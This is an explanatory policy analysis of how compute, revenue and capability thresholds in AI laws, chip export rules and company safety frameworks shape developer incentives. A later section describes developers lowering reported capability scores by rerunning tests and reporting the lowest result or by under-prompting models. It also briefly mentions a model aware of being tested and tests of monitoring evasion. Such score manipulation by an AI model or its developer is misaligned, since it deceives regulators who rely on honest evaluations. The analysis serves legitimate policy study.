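The two thresholds phase in duties only for a company that reaches 10^26 operations before it reaches $500 million in revenue. A company that already earns billions takes on both sets of duties with its first model above 10^26, so it faces a single cliff. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* says a handful of companies exceed both thresholds, so the lighter tier may rarely matter except to fast-growing startups.

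New York's fee could be a large or small part of the added burden of crossing the thresholds. *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026), a section of the state code, bars companies above both thresholds from operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and pay their share of the regulator's costs. The RAISE Act requires "pro rata" shares without saying what they should be proportional to. If the regulator costs $5 million a year and covers five companies with combined revenue of $50 billion, a company with $500 million in revenue would pay $1 million if the shares are equal, or $50,000 if they are based on revenue.

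Neither state's regulator can change the thresholds itself. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise lawmakers each year on whether to update the definitions. It must consider how early a developer can tell that a rule will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

### Tests that combine two measures

In California and New York, the upper tier applies only to developers that exceed both thresholds. Lawmakers could instead have required only one, and the table shows how that would change which companies the tier covers.

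| Training compute | Annual revenue | Covered if both lines are needed | Covered if either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26 | $2 billion | Yes | Yes |
| 2 × 10^26 | $100 million | No | Yes |
| 5 × 10^25 | $2 billion | No | Yes |
| 5 × 10^25 | $100 million | No | No |

If a rule covers only companies above two thresholds, a company can avoid it by staying below whichever is cheaper to stay below, but if exceeding either threshold is enough, it has to stay below both. In the firm model, suppose a company is 3 units above the threshold on each of two measures, reducing either measure to its threshold costs 4.5 in lost profit, and being covered by the rule costs 8. The company will avoid a rule that requires exceeding both thresholds, because reducing one measure costs only 4.5. It will comply with a rule that requires exceeding only one, because it would have to reduce both measures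 to avoid the rule, which would cost 9.

A test that requires both high compute and high revenue leaves out companies that lawmakers may not want to burden, such as a startup that has spent all its money on one large model. An either-or test works better when each measure indicates danger on its own. Revenue doesn't, since a supermarket chain with a small language model would qualify on revenue alone. The EU uses an either-or test for systemic risk, under which a model can be covered through its compute or through designation.

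The original RAISE Act shows how a second condition can narrow a rule over time. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, the Act covered a model only if training took more than 10^26 operations and the compute cost more than $100 million. At $2 per chip-hour, the two thresholds nearly coincide. If the price fell to $1, training a model with 10^26 operations would cost about $57 million, and a developer could use almost 1.8 × 10^26 operations without being covered.

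The law originally had other spending tests. JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety* describes one that covered some smaller models trained with the help of a larger one if the compute cost more than $5 million. A developer counted as large once it had trained a covered model and spent more than $100 million in total on training such models. Because that total could only rise, a developer could not get back below the line by cutting its budget. The amendment replaced this test with annual revenue, which can fall. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%. The limit for a first violation is now $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one can cost up to $3 million instead of $30 million.

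### Chips built to fall below the limit

The clearest example of companies designing around a computing threshold involves chips rather than models. In October 2022, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring an export licence for sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. A chip needed a licence only if it both had a performance score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The score is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with a score of 4,992 (312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers) and a data exchange speed of 600 gigabytes per second.

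Nvidia soon released a version for China, the A800, which processed data just as fast but exchanged it with other chips at only 400 gigabytes per second. It later released a more powerful chip with the same kind of change, the H800, whose processing score of about 15,800 was more than three times the limit. Because the rule covered only chips that met both conditions, Nvidia could avoid it by reducing the data transfer speed, which mattered less to its customers.

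BIS closed this gap in October 2023. It dropped the data-exchange condition, so a score of 4,800 was enough to require a licence. It also added a second measure, *performance density*, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a score of only 1,600 needed a licence if its density was at least 5.92. Without the density test, buyers could have matched a large chip by combining several small, efficient ones.

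The 2023 rule also introduced a lighter middle tier for chips with scores from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, and for chips with scores of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Exporters could notify the government 25 days before shipping these chips instead of applying for an ordinary licence.

Nvidia then designed chips to fall just below the new lines. Its H20 had a score of 2,368, 1.3% below 2,400, and a density of about 2.9. The RTX 4090 D, a graphics card for the Chinese market, had a score of about 4,707, 2% below 4,800, while the ordinary version scored about 5,285. Some chips still bunched just below the lighter tier's lower edge, but the rule did make the chips weaker, as intended. The H20's score was 85% lower than the H800's.

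The H20 also had faster memory than the H100. Memory speed matters a great deal when a model is answering users, but the 2023 rule didn't measure it. In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too, though it began granting licences later that year. In January 2026, BIS agreed to consider applications to sell some stronger chips to China case by case, provided that their score was below 21,000 and their memory speed was below 6,500 gigabytes per second. A manufacturer therefore could not make a chip qualify by weakening only one feature.

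### Do AI developers bunch?

The available data cannot show whether AI developers keep their models just below thresholds, as Nvidia did with its chips. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the EU's 10^23 line and another 126 that might be above it. Because more than a third of these models could be on either side of the line, researchers can't measure a spike just below it.

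Many developers have crossed the 10^25 line. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above it by June 2025, before the EU's duties began. So the line was not a general barrier, but this count does not measure how many developers stopped short of it.

Some models are below a line because their developers found a more efficient way to train them. DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released in December 2024, uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token (a fragment of text) and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Under the approximation in the EU guidelines, training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for this model. The company could have used three times as much compute and still been below 10^25, so the threshold does not explain why it didn't use more.

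Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, but this too is weak evidence that the company was avoiding the threshold. When California passed SB 53, its legislature noted that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so a company like Anthropic would gain little by staying below the line. A developer that already has one model above the line would gain even less, because it has written its framework and set up its reporting. Keeping its next model smaller would spare it only the work specific to that model. Avoidance is more likely among developers about to train their first model above the line.

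With better data, researchers could separate avoidance from efficiency by looking for the following patterns.

| Comparison | If developers are avoiding the line | If training is becoming more efficient |
|---|---|---|
| Where models fall | Many just below the line, few just above | Spread over a wide range |
| After lawmakers announce or move a line | The cluster appears or moves with it | No sudden change |
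| At 10^26, richer and poorer developers | More clustering among those with over $500 million in revenue, who face a larger step | Similar patterns in both groups |
| At 10^25, models never offered in the EU | No cluster | Same pattern as other models |

Even a real cluster just below a threshold might be hard to see, since compute estimates can be 30% too high or too low. Compute totals would also miss one kind of avoidance. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that current thresholds count the compute used in training but not in later use, so developers can shift some computation to stages the rules don't count.

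New York will publish a list of the companies that have filed disclosure statements. The list will identify developers above both thresholds, but not the developers just below them that a study of bunching would need.

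## Proposals for grading AI duties by scale and capability

Several proposals would change what the thresholds in AI laws measure, add more levels, or make some duties grow with the developer.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which a group of academics wrote at the governor's request, observes that most risks vary continuously, while thresholds divide developers into separate groups. It still accepts thresholds as necessary. It advises lawmakers to pick a trigger measure that suits the rule's purpose, and compares four kinds of measure.

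| Kind of measure | Example | When a developer knows the figure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Headcount | At any time | Misses small firms with powerful models |
| Cost | Training compute | Before training, as an estimate | Becomes a poorer guide to ability as algorithms improve |
| Model | Score on a test of hacking ability | After training | Experts disagree about which tests to trust |
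| Impact | Number of business users | After release | Developers of open models may not know it |

The timing of a measure limits which duties it can trigger. Lawmakers can hardly expect a developer to have managed its training data in a certain way if the developer learns only after release that the law applies. The report therefore suggests using compute, if at all, as an easy-to-apply first filter to pick out developers for closer scrutiny. It also recommends that lawmakers be able to replace the measure as well as change the threshold.

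One of its proposals is a scalable duty to report harmful incidents, under which developers would have to provide more supporting documents for more severe incidents. A developer couldn't avoid this duty by staying small, because the burden depends on the severity of the incident.

### The company or the model

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues against basing thresholds on individual models. A fixed threshold eventually covers smaller firms that may be unable to comply, because today's most advanced models soon become ordinary. Developers also update their models almost weekly, so it is hard to tell which version a rule covers. Thresholds that lawmakers set before 2024 missed the first reasoning models, which gained much of their ability in a later stage of training.

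Ball would regulate the company instead, including its internal models and research practices. In a paper later in 2025, Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan suggested a company's total spending on AI research and development as a possible trigger.

A limit on a company's total training compute is harder to avoid than a limit on each model. A developer with enough chips for 5 × 10^26 FLOP a year could train six models of 8 × 10^25 FLOP each, and none would reach the American threshold of 10^26. All six would count towards a limit on the company's yearly total. The company would still face a cliff at that limit, but it would have to cut back its whole research programme to stay below it.

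The California Report's main objection is that a headcount or revenue test can miss small companies that build influential and risky models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek has done, and can cover a huge firm that is only experimenting with AI. A threshold based on AI research spending would address the second problem but would still miss a small, efficient developer with a dangerous model.

Ball's own scheme has no size threshold, because it is voluntary. Developers could opt into oversight by a government-authorised private body in return for protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. This pairs the burden with a benefit, as Fennell recommends for legal categories in general. However, a developer with few assets has less to lose in court, so the scheme may not attract the companies that most need oversight.

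### Graded audits and graded access

In April 2024, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published a model bill that sorted AI systems into four levels of concern, from low to extremely high. The bill, which never became law, would have required permits for high-concern systems. Its levels would have spread out some of the burden, but a system either needs a permit or doesn't, so the largest increase in burden would probably still have come at the permit threshold.

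Audit requirements are easier to divide into levels. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance. At the first, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess a particular system. At the second, they see more confidential information and examine the company as a whole. At the fourth, they could rule out serious deception by the company. The paper recommends the first level for frontier developers in general and the second, in the near term, for those closest to the state of the art. The third and fourth are not yet feasible, so a regulator could use only the first two for now.

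The paper counts a system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. This threshold rises as the technology improves, without new legislation, so a small firm isn't covered merely because an older level of capability has become cheap to develop. But a developer can't be sure in advance whether it will be covered, since that depends on its rivals' progress. A model that can help someone build a weapon also remains dangerous after better models move it out of the frontier category.

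*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes sorting AI models into tiers that determine who may use them. Anyone could download models in the lowest tier, which is for learning. Researchers and businesses would use the middle tier, under checks that tighten as models become more capable. Only vetted organisations could use the top tier, and developers could not publish those models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

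A model's tier is the highest it reaches on any of four tests: capability, autonomy, field of use, and purpose and safety record. For example, a model with middling capability scores moves towards the top tier if it can work for long periods without supervision. Training compute can raise a model's tier but not lower it. A developer therefore has to stay below the line on every test to avoid the stricter rules.

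The boundary of the top tier would be a very large notch for a company whose business depends on publishing weights. The paper acknowledges that restricting access would concentrate powerful AI in fewer hands, and that some developers would publish their weights anyway.

### Capability levels in companies' own frameworks

AI companies already use capability thresholds in their voluntary safety frameworks. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers specify dangerous abilities in advance and link test results to decisions about development and release. In one kind of test, novices carry out a harmless imitation of the main steps of a biological attack, some with the model's help and some without, and testers compare the two groups' success rates.

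OpenAI's framework, as revised in April 2025, has two main capability levels. It requires safeguards before release for models at the "High" level, which could make existing routes to severe harm easier. For models at the "Critical" level, which could open up new routes, it also requires safeguards during development. Anthropic has linked its capability thresholds to numbered sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels. In May 2025, it applied the third level to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model had passed the relevant threshold.

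Google DeepMind defines "critical capability levels" and sets alert thresholds below them so that it has time to prepare. In 2025, it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached an alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, but not the critical level. An early warning makes sense because a model's abilities can rise between tests and safeguards can take months to build. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) similarly recommends margins of safety to allow for errors in estimating risk.

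An alert threshold adds a small step before a large one, bringing some of the work forward but leaving most of the burden at the critical level. The companies also choose their own thresholds and can revise them, so a company that finds a threshold inconvenient can change it more easily than it can hold back its model.

Even a well-placed line depends on a test hard enough to show that a model is below it. The LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* warns that such tests are becoming scarce. Companies partly justify releasing a model by putting an upper limit on its risk. A model that fails a hard test is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes every available test could be any distance above the line.

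### Frontier models below the compute threshold

Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP weakens the case for any rule that relies on that figure alone. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed account of the article, reports that Kaplan also predicts that as AI speeds up research, a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP on a single model, even if it placed no limits on its own progress.

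Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it. This view supports measuring a company's total compute instead of the amount used for one model.

IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that since June Anthropic has recommended a lower training-compute threshold for large developers, 10^25 FLOP. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than they do.

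David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a 10^25 FLOP threshold would burden smaller developers and give richer ones an advantage. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks said that leading models take about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold. That figure is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's disclosure. But in a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread, Vladimir Nesov points out that the disclosure covers only "most" Claude models, so the largest may have used more. Limiting the rule to large developers would also address part of Sacks's objection.

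A lower threshold would probably not solve the problem for long. If training became four times as efficient each year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take only 10^25 about 20 months from now.

### A limit on pretraining loss

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), proposes a different common measure for AI developers, *pretraining loss*. Developers train a model to predict text before they apply reinforcement learning, and the loss measures how badly it predicts that text. They would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not pass each limit until they had better ways to understand and monitor their models.

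Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit. One problem is that loss does not reflect what a model learns after the loss is measured. The table shows OpenAI's published losses beside scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, as 机器之心 reports them.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
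| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A developer that had agreed not to go below 0.89 could have built o3 but not GPT-4.5, although o3 scored 12 points higher.

The second problem is that a developer can make its model's loss look worse at almost no cost, for example by changing how training ends. Customers pay for a useful model and don't care about its loss. In the firm model, k is therefore very low, so many developers would stay on the permitted side of the line. Lowering a capability score is more expensive, because the developer has to sell a worse product or lie about the result.

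*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Such a model could be highly capable, but its loss would be infinite. An auditor would notice this at once, but someone might have to read the training code and data to catch subtler tricks.

Loss per token is also hard to compare between companies. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) notes that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two equally good models each have a total loss of 900 on the same passage. If one model splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,200, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.75. Measuring loss per character would remove this difference if both companies used the same text.

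Kaplan's third concern is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards smaller base models with more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Anthropic ran four of its 2026 models through the same later stages of training and then audited them for misaligned behaviour. The score, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this preliminary evidence, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most aware that it might be in a test. If the result holds up, developers who avoided the threshold this way would cause harm as well as waste effort.

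Larsen and colleagues still think a limit on loss would be better than none. They worry more that companies would keep improving their algorithms while the limit held, and would advance very quickly once someone relaxed or broke it.

Kaplan proposes tracking four measures together: loss as an early warning, a capability index after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The combination would be harder to game than any single number, but it would also require agreeing on every measure and verifying each one.

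### How test noise softens a cliff

If a regulator used a capability score as the trigger for duties, a model's result would vary with the choice of questions and with chance. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4, which suggests a standard error of about 2 points.

Let F be the cost of the duties above the line and σ the standard error. If test errors follow a normal distribution, a model's result is above the line with probability Φ((score − line)/σ), where "score" means the model's true score and Φ is the normal cumulative probability. The burden a developer should expect is therefore:

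F × Φ((score − line)/σ)

The table applies this to duties that cost €10 million and a standard error of 2 points.

| True score relative to the line | Chance that the duties apply | Expected burden | Chance that two equal models get different results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points below | 2% | €0.2 million | 4% |
| 2 points below | 16% | €1.6 million | 27% |
| At the line | 50% | €5.0 million | 50% |
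| 2 points above | 84% | €8.4 million | 27% |
| 4 points above | 98% | €9.8 million | 4% |

The expected burden rises gradually, even though the law imposes the duties all at once at the threshold. It rises fastest at the threshold, where each extra point adds F/(σ√(2π)), or about €2 million.

The noisy test can remove the incentive to hold back. Suppose a developer earns €3 million more for each point of ability. With a perfect test, it would gain by weakening any model up to 3.3 points above the line, since it would save €10 million and lose less than that in earnings. With the noisy test, giving up a point saves at most about €2 million on average, which is less than the €3 million in lost earnings, so the developer builds the best model it can.

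A developer that earns only €1 million per point would still hold back, and would do best to aim about 2.4 points below the line in case of an unlucky result. Noise can therefore move a cluster of models further down and spread it out, making the cluster harder for researchers to detect.

The drawback is unfairness. Two identical models at the line have a 50% chance of getting different results, in which case one developer pays €10 million and the other pays nothing. Better testing reduces this problem but makes the cliff steeper. If the regulator averaged four independent tests, the standard error would fall to 1 point and the slope at the line would double to €4 million per point.

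If the duties could be scaled, a gradual increase written into the rules would be fairer than one that arises by accident. If the €10 million were phased in evenly over 10 points, each point would add €1 million, so a 2-point test error would change a developer's bill by €2 million. But, as Lewis argues, no existing scale has equal intervals.

### When developers run their own tests

A developer that runs the test itself can exploit random variation in the results. A model whose true score is 2 points above the threshold has an 84% chance of scoring above it on a single test. If the developer runs the test five times and reports the lowest result, the chance falls to 42%. The developer could also lower the score by giving the model poor instructions or too little time. A finer scale doesn't help, because when duties rise gradually with the score, every developer on the scale has a reason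 to lower its result by a few points.

The California Report warns of a more basic problem: many companies may conclude that a rule does not cover them if the decision is left to them. It illustrates this with an earlier AI law in New York.

Outside testers need access to the evidence and permission to use it. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the research group METR saw internal data and freely published its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. A regulator that can keep evidence confidential might reasonably accept such redactions in the published report, but it would have to see the full evidence before imposing a duty costing millions.

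Anthropic has since gone further. It says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams. This would make a score much harder to manipulate, as long as the company could not remove evaluators whose findings it disliked.

### A worked design

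A regulator could combine these ideas by using a different measure to trigger each kind of duty. The costs in the following example are invented.

All developers of general-purpose models above 10^23 FLOP would register by giving a contact name and an estimate of their compute, which would cost each developer €5,000. Even if each of the 201 models Epoch AI had identified above this line came from a different developer, registration would cost only about €1 million in total.

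Fees and audits would depend on how much a company spends each year on compute for AI development, including experiments and reinforcement learning. The fee would be 1% of spending above €10 million and pay for the auditors. Larger developers would therefore get longer and deeper audits.

Companies of any size would have to adopt safeguards, such as protecting a model's weights from theft, once the model reached a fixed capability threshold. Suppose these safeguards cost €10 million a year.

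An audit also takes up the developer's time, and much of this is an entry cost. If each audit used €200,000 of staff time, auditing every company that spends more than €10 million would create a new notch. The regulator could instead pick companies at random, with a 10% chance at €10 million of spending, 50% at €50 million and 100% from €100 million. The average cost of crossing the line would then be €20,000. Random selection treats similar companies differently in any one year, but this tends to even out over time.

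The table shows the yearly cost for four imaginary developers, including registration.

| Developer's spending on compute | Above the capability line? | Fee | Average staff time for audits | Safeguards | Total as a share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €5 million | No | None | None | None | 0.1% |
| €50 million | No | €0.4 million | €0.1 million | None | 1% |
| €50 million | Yes | €0.4 million | €0.1 million | €10 million | 21% |
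| €2 billion | Yes | €19.9 million | €0.2 million | €10 million | 1.5% |

The graduated part of the design barely discourages growth, because between €10 million and €100 million, each extra euro of compute adds about 1.2 cents to a developer's costs. The third developer, a small company with a powerful model, still faces a steep cliff at the capability line.

As with Finland's VAT returns, making entry cheaper would do more than smoothing the fee further, which would not help this company. For example, the company could run its model in a data centre that already met the security standard. If this cut the cost of the safeguards to €3 million, the loss from companies holding back at that line would fall by 84% in the firm model.

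### Can the regulator check the figures?

Spending on compute is fairly easy to verify from invoices and audited accounts. Companies that own their chips have no invoices for each use, so the regulator would need to value their chip-hours at a standard price. The regulator would also have to add together the spending of companies under common ownership.

The capability score is harder to verify, and more depends on it. Outside testers would run the test, using questions that developers had not seen. To allow for noise, the regulator could set the threshold below the level it considered dangerous. With a standard error of 2 points and a margin of 4 points, a model exactly at the dangerous level would escape the safeguards about 2% of the time, but many models below that level would need safeguards too. Averaging four tests would halve the margin required for the same protection, so spending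 more on testing would reduce the number of models covered unnecessarily.

### Why the safeguards stay at a fixed line

Grading the safeguards would make the cliff at the threshold smaller, but it could leave a dangerous model badly protected. Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of contributing to a disaster that costs €10 billion, an expected loss of €100 million. Full safeguards cost €10 million and prevent 90% of that loss. If half the safeguards cost half as much and prevented 45% of the loss, requiring only half would save the developer €5 million, but society's expected loss would be €45 million higher. Half the safeguards might also provide much less than half the protection, because a thief needs only one unprotected route to steal the model.

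Blocking a release is similarly hard to divide into steps, because a model is either on the market or not, wherever lawmakers set the level of harm. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), a draft federal bill from Anthropic would let the government block only models that threatened harm above the levels that define catastrophic risk in California and New York. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objects that the draft's terms are a poor starting point for negotiations with Congress.

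A sharp increase in duties at a capability threshold may also do some good. A developer that keeps its model less capable to stay below the threshold is doing what the rule intends, like a factory that fits better filters to stay below an emissions limit. This holds only if the model really is less capable, so for capability thresholds, honest testing matters more than phasing in duties gradually.
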